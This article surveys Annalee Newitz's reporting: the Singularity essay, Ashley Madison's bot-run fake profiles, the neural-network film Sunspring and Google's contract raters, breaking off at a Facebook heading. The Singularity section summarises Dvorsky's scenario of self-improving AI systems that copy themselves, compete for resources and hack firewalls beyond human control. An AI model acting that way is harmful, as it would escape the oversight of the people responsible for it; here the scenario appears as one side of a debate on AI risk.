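# Annalee Newitz at Ars Technica: reporting on AI, automation and platforms

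## From io9 to Ars Technica

Annalee Newitz (born 1969) is an American journalist and novelist who writes about science, technology and the future. They founded io9, a website about science and science fiction, in 2008. In 2015 they edited the technology site Gizmodo, and that December they joined Ars Technica, another technology site, as tech culture editor. Their first novel, *Autonomous*, came out in 2017. In 2026 they became editor-in-chief of the revived science fiction magazine *Starlog*. Newitz has used they/them pronouns since 2019, so older sources often use "she".

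At Ars Technica, Newitz covered subjects including a film scripted by a neural network and the contract workers who score Google's search results. Newitz had earlier written an essay against the idea of a technological Singularity and investigated a dating site that passed software off as women.

io9 belonged to Gawker Media, a blog company better known for sarcasm, and its hopefulness was partly the owner's idea. In a farewell post on Gizmodo, dated 30 November 2015, Newitz recalled that Gawker's founder, Nick Denton, had wanted a site that went beyond pop culture and would be "a beacon of optimistic futurism". Newitz and their co-founder, Charlie Jane Anders, had a model in *Omni*, Kathy Keeton's magazine, which ran real science beside science fiction. Gawker was selling or closing several of its other sites at the time, and the two founders did not expect theirs to last more than a year.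 (This is a departing editor's version, and a friendly one.)

In January 2015 Gawker put io9's staff of 11 and Gizmodo's 22 under Newitz. *Annalee Newitz to Institute Future Initiative at Gizmodo* (Stubby the Rocket, 2015), published under the house byline of the science fiction site Reactor, quoted the announcement, in which Newitz promised journalism that "combines speculative wonder with skepticism and hard truths". After ten months of running both sites, Newitz left for Ars Technica. "I'm not actually interested in being a manager," Newitz wrote in the farewell post. "I want to write." The new job would let them spend all their time on "the cultural impact of technology and science".

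Newitz's job as tech culture editor at Ars Technica probably ended by the middle of 2018, and by September 2019 at the latest. A press release of 23 May 2018 from the InterPlanetary Festival (2018), an event in Santa Fe, gave them that title. But the festival's speaker page, InterPlanetary Festival's *Annalee Newitz*, described them as an editor-at-large at Ars Technica and a freelancer elsewhere. An editor-at-large usually contributes from outside the daily staff. The page calls *Autonomous* a Nebula Award nominee, which dates the text to the first half of 2018. Newitz used almost the same words in the first person in an undated biography, Gray Area's *Annalee Newitz*, so they probably supplied the festival's text too. That makes the speaker page better evidence than the press release, which may have reused an old title. Escape Pod's *Annalee Newitz*, a biography from before September 2019,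 mentions Ars Technica only in a list of places that had published them. It is unclear when Newitz stopped being an editor-at-large, because the radio programme Science Friday kept that title on their guest page for years afterwards.

### The essay on the Singularity

The Singularity is a predicted point at which technology, above all AI smarter than people, transforms human life. Newitz argued against the idea in an io9 essay now on Gizmodo, *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*. The blog Futurismic discussed the essay and credited it to Newitz, as did another blogger, who gave its title as *The Singularity won't be Heaven*. It probably dates from the second half of 2010. It links to an earlier io9 explainer that *A futurist post* (2010) quoted on 10 May, and Futurismic's discussion appears shortly before a post on a German dispute over Google Street View from late that year.

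Newitz opens by describing a believer in the Singularity they once met, who claimed that eating potato chips after it happened would be ecstatic because people's senses would be so much sharper. The man wanted a more intense version of the present. Newitz compares this to the Heaven taught in Sunday school, with AI and nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) in place of God. Newitz objects that this picture leaves out how a powerful technology changes the society that adopts it.

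Newitz's first example is penicillin, described as a "Singularity-level technology" because it lengthened lives and cured diseases that had killed people for centuries. Then bacteria mutated, nastier infections appeared, and researchers had to look to probiotics and gene therapy to address a problem that could not have existed before the drug. Penicillin did create a new problem while solving an old one, but Newitz goes too far in writing that it left people "just as vulnerable to disease" in the long run. Resistance has made the drug less effective, but in countries with antibiotics, bacterial infections still kill far fewer people than they did before the 1940s.

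Industrialisation is the stronger example. Newitz writes that pamphleteers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries predicted an age of leisure. Friedrich Engels then walked through Manchester in the 1840s, saw what pollution and factory towns had done to people, and wrote *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, a book that would have stunned reformers fifty years earlier. Newitz acknowledges that industry laid the foundations of a more productive society and improved many working lives, but it also changed the planet so much that it is only a slight exaggeration to say nobody now lives on the same one people did in 1750.

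Newitz then argues that technologies on this scale change what people want, so a forecast based on today's wishes will be wrong even if every machine in it works. Newitz suggests that anyone who did live forever would become so different that "living forever" would no longer mean the same thing. Heaven, by contrast, never changes. People could foresee some side effects of these technologies and prepare for them, but they are bad at this when they are expecting paradise.

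Newitz ends with a test for any story about the future. If the story promises things that sound like religion, or describes a world where today's problems are gone and no new ones have arisen, or where human history no longer matters, the teller is "in the fog of Singularity thinking". A story that includes consequences, complications and several possible outcomes is closer to the truth.

The title overstates the argument. Newitz accepts that transformative technologies arrive, and counts at least two that already have. The Futurismic blogger also understood the argument to be that technological leaps will come, but with the same problems as earlier ones. The argument holds up well as an answer to people who expect a perfect future.

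The problem with Newitz's test is that darker predictions can pass it. One is that machines will surpass human beings, who may lose control of them or die. That prediction promises no Heaven and involves many consequences and complications, so it passes easily. The view was not obscure in 2010. Futurismic carried a passage from around that time by Michael Anissimov, who argued that powerful AIs "will have no automatic reason to be friendly to us" and that extinction was likely unless programmers built in concern for people from the start.

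io9 ran a fuller version in 2014, when Dvorsky and Naam, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, took opposite sides. George Dvorsky wrote for the site. Ramez Naam is a novelist and futurist whom a writer in *Popular Science* had just described as a "Singularity skeptic".

Dvorsky's argument requires only narrow but powerful AI, not a machine that is conscious or has a human-like mind. He imagines a growing population of expert systems, each pursuing its own goal, whether the one its makers intended or an unintended one caused by poor programming. A few have the goal of improving themselves or designing a better successor. They copy themselves and compete for resources, at speeds people cannot follow and on a scale people cannot control. For this to go badly, their ability only has to rise very high, not infinitely, in a fairly short time, which he calls a fast take-off. Ordinary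 defences such as firewalls and antivirus software would probably fail, since a capable enough system could hack them. Dvorsky cites Stuxnet, the computer worm built by the United States and Israel, as an early sign of what could come. Military rivalry and commercial competition would push everyone to build stronger systems. One proposed remedy was a safe "seed AI" from which all later systems would descend, but he thought it would be very hard to make, and just as hard to stop other developers from ignoring it.

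In Newitz's two examples, penicillin and Manchester, people could still notice the damage and respond to it. Doctors could look for other treatments, and Engels could write his book. Dvorsky worries that people might lose that ability. The historical cases give no reason to think they would keep it, because in neither did the technology compete with its makers at thinking. Newitz's line "The future is a mutated bacteria that you never saw coming" fits Dvorsky's worry rather well.

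Naam, who shared Newitz's dislike of the Singularity's religious air, tried to answer Dvorsky by explaining why machines could not outpace their makers. He said that many interesting computing problems are NP-hard, so exponentially more computing power yields only roughly linear progress. He pointed to drug research, where discovery has slowed even as tools have improved. He also argued that corporations are already a sort of superhuman intelligence bent on growth, yet they have not shown runaway growth. In his view, the technology that creates a danger can also help contain it. Cheap gene sequencing might help a terrorist design a germ, but it also lets a doctor in the field identify a new virus quickly.

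These are real arguments, but most of them are about speed. Naam fully accepted that people could in principle build machines smarter than themselves, and agreed that the risks grow as technology gets more powerful. Dvorsky admitted to being "on the fence" about a fast take-off, but replied that a system past a certain threshold might not need vast processing power to do serious harm. They eventually agreed that the word "Singularity" had become too vague to be useful. They settled little about the danger itself, and nothing in Newitz's essay would have settled it.

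### The women of Ashley Madison

In the summer of 2015, while at Gizmodo, Newitz investigated the simple software used by Ashley Madison, a dating site for people who wanted affairs. Men had to pay to send messages, and the site's parent company, Avid Life Media, took in $115.5 million in 2014. On 18 August 2015, a hacker group called Impact Team released the site's member database. It held about 37 million profiles, some 31 million of them men's and 5.5 million women's.

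Newitz wanted to know how many of the women were real. Three columns in one table appeared, from their names, to record when a member had last read a message, answered one or started a chat. These columns contained dates for far more men than women. After consulting two analysts, Newitz concluded that at most about 12,000 of the female profiles belonged to women who had used the site. The article appeared on 26 August, according to Fortune (2015). In the Australian edition of Gizmodo, Newitz compared the site to "a science fictional future where every woman on Earth is dead" and an engineer has replaced them with bad robots.

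The next day, Gizmodo published a second article, *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, for which Newitz searched the company's leaked emails. Managers there were ordering fake female profiles, which they called "angels", country by country. One message from July 2013 listed 500 finished for India and others under way for Japan, the Netherlands and Portugal. An employee who asked whether he could reuse photographs in different states was told no, because many members travelled and might spot the duplicates. People were still creating the profiles by hand, and Noel Biderman, the chief executive, complained that his staff had failed to automate the work.

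The first finding turned out to be wrong. The company said publicly that a reporter had misread the fields in the data, and Newitz, who had by now gone through the site's source code from a second leak, agreed the same day. Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* explained the error. The three columns recorded the last time one of the company's bots had contacted a member, not anything members did. The code referred to 550 tables, but the hackers had released only four, and those held no record of human activity. A software developer, Jake Perkowski, and a Gizmodo commenter using the name Mr. Falcon had worked this out from the code, and Newitz checked the relevant passages and credited both.

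So the figure of 12,000 was worthless as a count of women, but the same columns were direct evidence of how the company used its bots. The bots had sent mail to about 20 million of the 31 million men and opened chats with about 11 million. Another column marked 70,572 accounts as hosts for bots, of which 70,529 were female and 43 male.

Newitz also used the code and its programmers' comments to reconstruct how the system worked. A program called an "engager" took over one of the dormant angel profiles and used it to approach a man. The bots started at random times so that they would not all appear at once. The developers wanted a chat bot for every state that had non-paying men. The bot opened with a line from a fixed list ("hi", "u busy?", "anybody home? lol"), and if the man answered, it sent a longer flirtatious message. Newitz inferred from other parts of the code that it then most likely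 pressed him to buy credits. The engineers had to exempt the bots from the site's spam filter.

Newitz also wrote again about women on the site, after hearing from dozens of readers. Many were women who had enjoyed using it, and some readers asked how it treated women seeking women. The database held more than 770,000 accounts of women seeking women, none of them a bot host. Newitz could not say how many were active, or whether the company had built its bots because real women were scarce or because a man who met a real woman might stop paying.

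The mistake was serious and public, since the first article had been built around the number. Newitz retracted it in the opening paragraph of the new article, and Gizmodo put a note at the top of the emails story. The company itself later supported the main charge, that it used bots to get money out of men. Fortune (2016) reported that in July 2016 its new managers confirmed through an Ernst & Young audit that Ashley Madison had used bots, and said that it had stopped entirely by late 2015. They put the ratio of men to women at five to one. That is close to the ratio in the raw count of leaked profiles, but it doesn't show how many of the women ever wrote to anyone.

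## Sunspring, a film written by a neural network

On 9 June 2016, less than a year after Newitz's Ashley Madison articles, Ars Technica released *Sunspring*, a short science fiction film scripted by a neural network, a program that picks up patterns from examples. Newitz wrote the accompanying article, *Movie written by algorithm turns out to be hilarious and intense*. The account of the article below relies entirely on passages quoted by students, journalists and a museum.

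The Australian museum ACMI quotes the opening of Newitz's article. Newitz introduces H, who wears a shiny gold jacket; H2, who is playing with computers; and C, who announces that he has to "go to the skull" and sticks his face into some green lights. Newitz writes that it sounds like a typical B-movie, except that "it was written entirely by an AI".

The film's makers, Oscar Sharp and Ross Goodwin, met at New York University. Sharp was a British director, and Goodwin had written presidential proclamations in the Obama White House before he took up programming. According to Nautilus' *Best Screenplay Goes to the Algorithms*, by the historian of science Arthur I. Miller, Sharp wanted to splice together random pieces of other films, and Goodwin suggested generating a script instead.

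They entered the Sci-Fi London film festival's 48-hour challenge. Under the rules on the festival's site, each team gets a title, a list of props, a line of dialogue and an optional theme, then has two days to write, shoot and deliver a five-minute film. CBS News' *Movie written by artificial intelligence is strange and hilarious* lists some of the network's prompts: the title "Sunspring", a future of mass unemployment in which young people have to sell their blood, and a man pulling a book from a shelf.

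Accounts of the number of training scripts range from dozens to hundreds, perhaps because some count only films and others include television episodes. The films were mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, among them *Ghostbusters* and *The Fifth Element*. According to Miller, the scripts also included every episode of *Star Trek* and *The X-Files*. Sci-Fi-London's *48 Hour Challenge Awards* (2016) lists Frank Spotnitz, a longtime writer and producer on *The X-Files*, as a member of that year's jury, so he was probably judging a film written by a program trained partly on his own dialogue. *Sunspring* finished in the top ten of about a hundred entries and received an honourable mention.

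### How an LSTM writes

In an essay published that March, before the contest, Goodwin (2016) described the software he was using. Char-RNN, by Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, trains a network to predict text one character at a time. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a memory of earlier characters as it moves along a text. That memory is a long list of numbers. At each step the network takes in one character and updates every number in the list by the same rule:

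c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t

At each step t, the network updates the number from c_(t−1) to c_t. The new content, g_t, lies between −1 and 1. The forget gate, f_t, and the input gate, i_t, both lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old value to keep, and the input gate sets how much of the new content to add. The network recalculates f_t, i_t and g_t at every step from the latest character and a filtered copy of its previous memory.

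Suppose that one number in the memory tracks whether the text is inside a bracketed stage direction, and that it stands at 0.8. An ordinary letter arrives, with f_t = 0.95, i_t = 0.05 and g_t = 0.4. The new value is 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78, so almost nothing has changed. Then a closing bracket arrives, with f_t = 0.1, i_t = 0.9 and g_t = −0.8. The value drops to about −0.64, and the network now treats the stage direction as finished. (Real memories are seldom so easy to interpret.)

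Next, the network uses a filtered copy of the updated memory to give every possible next character a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

p_k = e^(s_k/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T)

Here s_k is the score of character k, p_k is its probability, and e is the constant 2.718. The sum Σ_j runs over all the possible characters, so that the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Say the text so far is "the sta" and only three characters are possible:

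| Next character | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (as in "star") | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| t (as in "station") | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| g (as in "stage") | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The software draws one character at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, feeds it back in and repeats the process. At temperature 1 it picks a character other than the most likely one about one time in three, and at 0.5 about one time in eight. Goodwin found that low temperatures gave grammatical but repetitive text, while high ones gave surprising text with more mistakes and some invented words.

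Training makes the scores useful. The software runs the network over the scripts and adjusts its weights so that the character that came next in the script gets a higher probability. Goodwin's models that winter had between 20 and 85 million weights. When the software corrects an error, it traces the cause back over only a fixed number of characters, and Karpathy warned in his documentation that a network might miss any pattern longer than that. A plot is too long to fit within that limit, though a short reply can, which is probably one reason why *Sunspring* has plausible sentences but no story.

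Most language models today use a different design, the transformer, which handles long texts far better. They still generate text by scoring the possible next pieces and usually picking one at random.

### What the people did

Although the network produced nearly all the words, people did almost all the other work. Goodwin and Sharp chose the training scripts and supplied the prompts. A piece from the screenwriting site ScreenCraft, carried by HuffPost, explained that the network handled names badly because they are harder to predict than other words. Goodwin therefore replaced the names in the training scripts with single letters. The generated script had two characters called H, and one of them became H2.

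Sharp cut lines to get the film under five minutes and dropped a scene that needed a truck because they didn't have one. Goodwin told Miller that Sharp "did not edit it for consistency or linearity". The version online runs about nine minutes, so it is probably longer than the one the jury saw. The musicians also chose among the generated lines for the song near the end, keeping those that suited their music.

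Sharp gave out the three parts at random, and then he and the actors had to make the script playable. When the script had a man "standing in the stars and sitting on the floor", Sharp staged a dream sequence. When it had H "taking his eyes from his mouth", Thomas Middleditch, who played H, spat out an eyeball. When it had H pull at the camera, the film then showed that he was holding nothing. FlowingData (2016) quotes Goodwin calling this "a brilliant human interpretation".

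This work is much of the reason the lines can play as a scene. In one exchange, quoted by Time Out, a woman says she doesn't want to be honest with a man, and he replies that she doesn't have to be a doctor. The reply is nonsense, but it sounds like an answer because people say "you don't have to" to reassure each other. The network was good at producing short patterns like this. One actor can say the line kindly or coldly, and the other can look hurt.

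The audience also contributes to the story. The cast played the script as a love triangle, although nothing in it specifies one. Knox (2016), in *Short sci-fi film written by an AI is absurdly human*, quotes Sharp telling Ars Technica that people have watched so many films with love triangles that they are "trained to see it". Viewers expect people in a room to want something from each other, and they will supply a motive if the acting gives them any reason to.

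The characters also keep saying that they don't know what is going on. *Nina's Annotation*, a student's post, quotes Goodwin's explanation from Newitz's article that characters in science fiction films are always "trying to understand the environment". That may be part of the reason, but an earlier failure of Goodwin's suggests that a network with little information also tends to produce common phrases. He had trained a different network to write a line of *X-Files* dialogue for any picture, and it gave every picture much the same line, such as "I don't know what to do". The repetition helps *Sunspring*, because three confused people make a believable situation and the audience is confused as well.

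Time Out's writer said that two minutes of trying to follow the dialogue in *Sunspring* made their brain ache, and thought the actors could only "almost transcend the gibberish".

### Tool or author

Newitz also asked what the program was. *When Annalee met Benjamin*, a University of Otago course blog, quotes the passage. Goodwin first said he was certain it was a tool, but finally conceded, "I think we need a new word for it." Sharp agreed. Newitz thought both men clearly believed there was "something magic" in what they had made, and found it easy to see why.

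Goodwin argued in his March essay that computers that write are tools, which no more replace writers than pianos replace pianists, and that the people who build them become "writers of writers". The comparison is weak, because a pianist chooses every note and Goodwin chose none of the sentences. ScreenCraft went further and said that the program was no more a screenwriter than the sheet of paper in a game of Mad Libs, where players fill the blanks in a story with random words. But people supply all the words in Mad Libs, whereas no person wrote the lines in *Sunspring*.

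A better argument is that the network had no purpose in writing. It could not tell whether a line was funny or revise a scene, and it would have continued a shopping list in the same way. If the script had libelled somebody, that person would have complained to Goodwin and Sharp.

One argument for calling the network an author is that nobody else wrote the sentences. Goodwin could not have predicted them, and he had found that LSTMs were less prone to copying their training text than the simpler methods he had used before. The crew also treated the script as fixed and had to interpret it, much as they might a dead playwright's. The Otago post adds that people also draw on everything they have watched, which is true, so reusing old material can't disqualify an author. But a human screenwriter also wants the audience to understand or feel something, and this network had no such aim.

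"Tool" is the better word for the 2016 program, but Goodwin had reason to dislike it, since people who use a tool usually know roughly what they will get.

The name "Benjamin" made the program look more like an author than it was. Its makers had called it Jetson. An interviewer questioned it at the award ceremony, and Big Think's *AI Computer Wrote This Movie, and It’s, Uh, Interesting* reprints the answers. When asked what was next, the program produced lines about a burning building and children reaching into a furnace, then "The party is with your staff", and then "My name is Benjamin". Film characters often introduce themselves, so the last line is unsurprising from a network trained on scripts. Nobody treated the lines about the furnace as fact, but Goodwin and Sharp adopted the name, and Newitz wrote that "The AI named itself Benjamin".

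Other writers also treated Benjamin as a person. Kermode (2016), reviewing the film, praised the work that had gone into "bringing Benjamin's vision to life". The most striking case is on Ars Electronica's festival page for *Sunspring*. According to the page, some human entrants cheated in the contest's online poll, and Benjamin then "began voting for himself 36,000 times per hour", until the organisers cancelled the poll. A text generator can't decide to rig a poll, so somebody must have set up software to do it, and naming Benjamin as the voter hides that person's role.

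"Named itself" describes a choice the program never made. In Newitz's favour, the article identified the program as an LSTM just before giving its name, and nobody was being tricked the way the men on Ashley Madison were. Still, Newitz could have explained more plainly where the name came from without losing the joke.

### Later films and later readers

Sharp and Goodwin kept using the name. *It's No Game* (2017), with David Hasselhoff, is about two Hollywood writers who learn that an algorithm will replace them. It placed third in that year's challenge, higher than *Sunspring* had, according to Sci-Fi-London (2017). For *Zone Out* (2018), the software put the faces of the *Sunspring* actors onto people in old public-domain films. The film historian Luke McKernan notes that the software still needed plot prompts and human help matching the footage to the dialogue. Sam Machkovech, not Newitz,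 wrote the Ars Technica article on *Zone Out*.

Peter Luisi directed *The Last Screenwriter* (2024), a 72-minute feature film, from a script by ChatGPT. A London cinema cancelled the premiere after complaints from the public.

When *Sunspring* came out, the technology blog Six Colors (2016) raised the question of how people would have received it without being told how it was made. Most would probably have taken it for a deliberate experiment or a very bad film. Researchers can now test this on readers using much better machine-written text.

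Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of leading American writing programmes and AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, 28 readers with the same training as the writers preferred the human prose by odds of nearly eight to one, while 516 general readers leaned towards the AI prose. After the researchers further trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works, the trained readers chose the AI passage as better written about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%.

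ScreenCraft predicted in 2016 that AI would never match a living screenwriter, "At least not in this lifetime". AI can now beat trained writers, at least in short passages of prose, and the models in this study date from 2024. The passages were too short to test plot, which *Sunspring* lacked. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used short stories instead, 100 by people on an online writing forum and 100 by AI. Readers who didn't know the source rated the two sets about equally creative.

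Telling readers whether a person or an AI wrote a passage can change how they judge it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people to compare a translated passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau with one by GPT-4 and choose which better matched a given style. People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

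Not every study has found this effect. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people one of two very short AI stories and found no reliable difference in ratings whether the label named a human, named an AI or was missing. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. But people typically thought the story had taken about two and a half hours to write when the label named a human, and six minutes when it named an AI.

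## The human work behind Google Search and Facebook's news list

In April 2017, Newitz published *The Secret Lives of Google Raters* in Ars Technica. The article is about Google's search quality raters, whose work the public mostly credits to software. They are contract workers who score search results so that Google can evaluate changes to its search engine, and there were more than 10,000 of them. The article's title and the other details given here come from independent accounts.

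According to Boing Boing's *Google order its secretive "raters'" hours cut, so now they're going public* (2017), Leapforce, one of the firms that supplied raters, told its workers that from 1 June they could work no more than 26 hours a week. Many had been working very long hours to make a living wage. Leapforce's explanation made little sense, and the workers concluded that Google had ordered the cut. They also spent hours on unpaid training because Google kept changing its criteria. Some of their tasks were really tests of their performance.

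The technology columnist Wendy Grossman, in *Google's You Tube rating illusion*, adds that the raters earned somewhat more than the minimum wage, had no health insurance and had to be logged in when tasks arrived. She also noted that these workers were losing hours just as Google was talking about using thousands of raters to deal with extremist videos on YouTube. In her view, the main reason for the cut was apparently to spare the contractor the cost of benefits. Large American employers must offer health insurance to people who average 30 hours a week or face a penalty, and a cap of 26 hours keeps workers below that threshold. Both accounts may be right, since Google could have ordered a cut that saved its contractor money, but neither includes an admission from Google.

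Grossman also quotes Sarah Roberts, a UCLA researcher who had spent five years travelling to study this kind of work. Roberts told Newitz, "Actually their AIs are people in the Philippines". That exaggerates the human role in Google Search, where software ranks the pages.

### Who employs the raters

The article also raised the question of who legally employs these workers. *The Secret Lives of Google Raters* (2017), a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says that Ars Technica used an earlier quotation from one of the firm's lawyers, Lorie Maring, about joint employment, in which two companies can both be a worker's legal employer. Maring said that the tax authorities once recognised only one employer, and that joint employment had become more accepted.

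Google and its suppliers share control over the raters' work. According to an NPR report, Michigan Public's *Google's 'Ghost Workers' are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023), raters get their assignments directly from Google. Google also writes the rules they follow. But a Google spokesperson told NPR that the suppliers manage all the terms of employment, including pay and benefits.

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes over workers' collective rights, has ruled on two other groups of contract staff, who worked on Google Help and YouTube Music. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that the board found Google's parent company, Alphabet, had enough control over them to count as their employer and had to negotiate with them. Alphabet refused and was still contesting the matter in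 federal court in February 2025. President Trump had just dismissed two senior Biden appointees at the board, partly over their view of when a company is liable for workers employed through another firm.

The cap on hours remained after the Australian company Appen bought Leapforce in 2017. In January 2023 Appen's raters got their first raise, from roughly $10–13 an hour to $14 or $14.50. In February about 50 Google workers rallied at the company's headquarters, and within weeks Appen raised the limit from 26 hours a week to 29. A rater earning the top rate could then make about $420 a week.

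Google's own standards for contractors' benefits, including health care and sick leave, apply only to people who are assigned to Google for at least 30 hours a week and have access to its corporate systems or campuses. One rater told NPR that people would be happy to work the extra hour needed to reach 30. That might not qualify them, because raters work from home and could still lack the required access.

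### From a query to a score

Google has published fairly detailed accounts of the job. Danny Sullivan (2020), its public liaison for Search, describes a typical task in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*. Google gives a group of raters a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries. For each query, the raters see two pages of results, one from the current search engine and one from a version Google is considering. They check every listed page against the query and look into the reputation of its source. For "carrot cake recipe", a rater might consider how clear the instructions are and whether the author is a reputable cook.

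According to Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview of the programme, raters judge each page in two ways. Page Quality runs from "Lowest" to "Highest" and measures how well the page achieves its purpose. The standards are stricter for subjects such as health and money, and a harmful or deceptive page gets the lowest rating. Needs Met runs from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets" and depends on the query. Someone in California who searches for "batman" almost certainly wants the superhero, so even a good page about the Turkish city of Batman is rated "Fails to Meet".

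In side-by-side tests, raters also say which set of results they prefer and why. Google may then try the change on a small share of real searches, usually starting at 0.1% or less, before its staff decide whether to launch it. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 719,326 search quality tests and 124,942 side-by-side experiments for 2023. Both are nearly twice Sullivan's figures for 2019. According to the overview, there were about 16,000 raters in late 2023, some 7,000 of them in North America.

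To compare two versions, engineers need to turn many ratings into one number. A standard measure is discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = Σ rel_i / log2(i+1)

Here i is a result's position on the page, rel_i is the score raters gave that result, and log2 is the logarithm to base 2. Σ adds up the terms for all the results. The divisor grows with the position, so a good page counts for less further down, where fewer people will see it. This is not Google's own formula, which the company has not disclosed.

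Suppose that someone searches for how to prune roses. Raters give a gardening society's guide 3, a blog post 2 and a shop selling secateurs 0. Version A lists the pages in that order, and version B reverses it:

| Position | Divisor | Version A: score | Version A: adds | Version B: score | Version B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 1.26 | 2 | 1.26 |
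| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Total | | | 4.26 | | 2.76 |

Both versions found the same three pages, but A scores higher because it puts the best one first. Engineers would average these totals over the whole sample of queries. A change that ruins the results for a few queries may still raise the average if it slightly improves many others.

The result also depends on accurate ratings. If a hurried rater had given the shop 3 and the guide 0, version B would have scored 4.26, and the worse version would have won. Random slips like this mostly cancel out over hundreds of queries, but mistakes that most raters make do not, such as misjudging a source because nobody has time to look into its reputation. So the raters' working conditions matter to people who use Google as well as to the raters.

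Google measures search quality with its IS score, short for "information satisfaction". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* reported that the company told a court it uses this score to set yearly quality goals. The score depends on what Google shows the raters. In the government's antitrust case against Google, lawyers asked the company's expert witness, Edward Fox, whether he knew what the gap between Google's and Bing's scores would be if raters saw desktop results. According to trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), he replied that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments on mobile, and that this was all he knew. The government argued that using only mobile results understated the quality of Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

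### What "not directly" leaves out

Sullivan writes that a rating "does not directly impact how this page or site ranks in Search". Raters could never score every page anyway, because there are hundreds of billions of them.

But the ratings do influence ranking in another way. Google acknowledged in its 2023 overview that they also give its systems positive and negative examples to learn from. In the same antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that two AI ranking models, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, rely mainly on search logs and raters' scores. In notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, a Google engineer said that raters' labels are used more widely. For most of its signals, the clues it uses to rank pages, Google fits a formula to data that include the text of pages, users' clicks and these labels.

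Google's statement is therefore true of one rating and one page, but misleading about the ratings as a whole. Once Google trains a model on the ratings, they affect pages that no rater has seen. The raters' shared assumptions can also get into the model, much like the biases in data that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson has studied.

Raters are supposed to contribute human judgement, yet much about the job discourages it. Colten Meisner, Brooke Erin Duffy and Malte Ziewitz interviewed 21 raters for *The Labor of Search Engine Evaluation* (2022) and found that the work becomes algorithmic. Google's rules fit that finding, since raters must pass a test on a guidebook of more than 160 pages, and Google asks for their best judgement but tells them to leave out their personal opinions. The disguised performance tests in Newitz's article also discourage raters from using their own judgement,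 because the safest answer is the one Google expects.

Some of this is necessary, because if every rater used a private standard, a difference between two versions of the search engine might only reflect who scored them. The 21 interviews can show how the job affects people, but not how many of the 10,000 or more raters are affected that way.

### Rating Gemini

Contractors now do similar work on Google's AI products, including its chatbot, Gemini. GlobalLogic, owned by Hitachi, had rated Google's search results for years, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. In 2023 it added "super raters", who judge what the AI writes. Varsha Bansal reported on these workers in the Guardian on 11 September 2025, after speaking to ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. She quotes the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who reproduced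 her report on his blog in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025).

One worker told Bansal that she received a prompt and two answers, chose the answer that better fitted the guidelines, and rated it for any violations. She also had to check whether answers were true and cited accurate sources. When two raters disagreed, they met to settle on a rating. In practice, she said, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. Agreement reached this way makes the ratings look more reliable than they are.

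Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. In December 2024 Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts on subjects they knew nothing about, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone just diagnosed with it googling what she was editing.

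The ten workers were all disillusioned, and happier colleagues may have had less reason to talk to a reporter. But Bansal's report also draws on new guidelines from April 2025, which the Guardian saw. They allowed the model to repeat hate speech that a user had typed, but not to produce its own. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed.

Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Its similar statement about search left out the training of ranking models, so this one is weak evidence that the ratings are not used for training. Asking people to choose between two answers is also a standard way of collecting data to train a chatbot.

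The question of who employed the raters arose again in February 2025, when a union complained to the labour board that GlobalLogic had fired a rater, Ricardo Levario, for starting discussions about pay. Google told Eidelson the workers were Hitachi's employees, not Alphabet's. It gave a similar answer when more than 200 raters lost their jobs that summer. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises an investigation by Wired, in which a worker said super raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Some feared they had been training their replacements, and internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was developing a system that could do the rating.

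AI raters also have weaknesses. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Mackenzie (2026) had language models judge how well passages answered search queries. The models consistently inflated the scores of passages that didn't meet the need behind the query, often with high confidence. Passage length and superficial matches in wording could also affect the scores. Inflation alone need not ruin a comparison between two search engines, because it may raise both scores equally, and in other tests AI judges have ranked competing systems much as human judges did. The effect of length is more worrying, because a version of the search engine could win merely by favouring passages of the length that the AI scores more highly.

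### Facebook's Trending list

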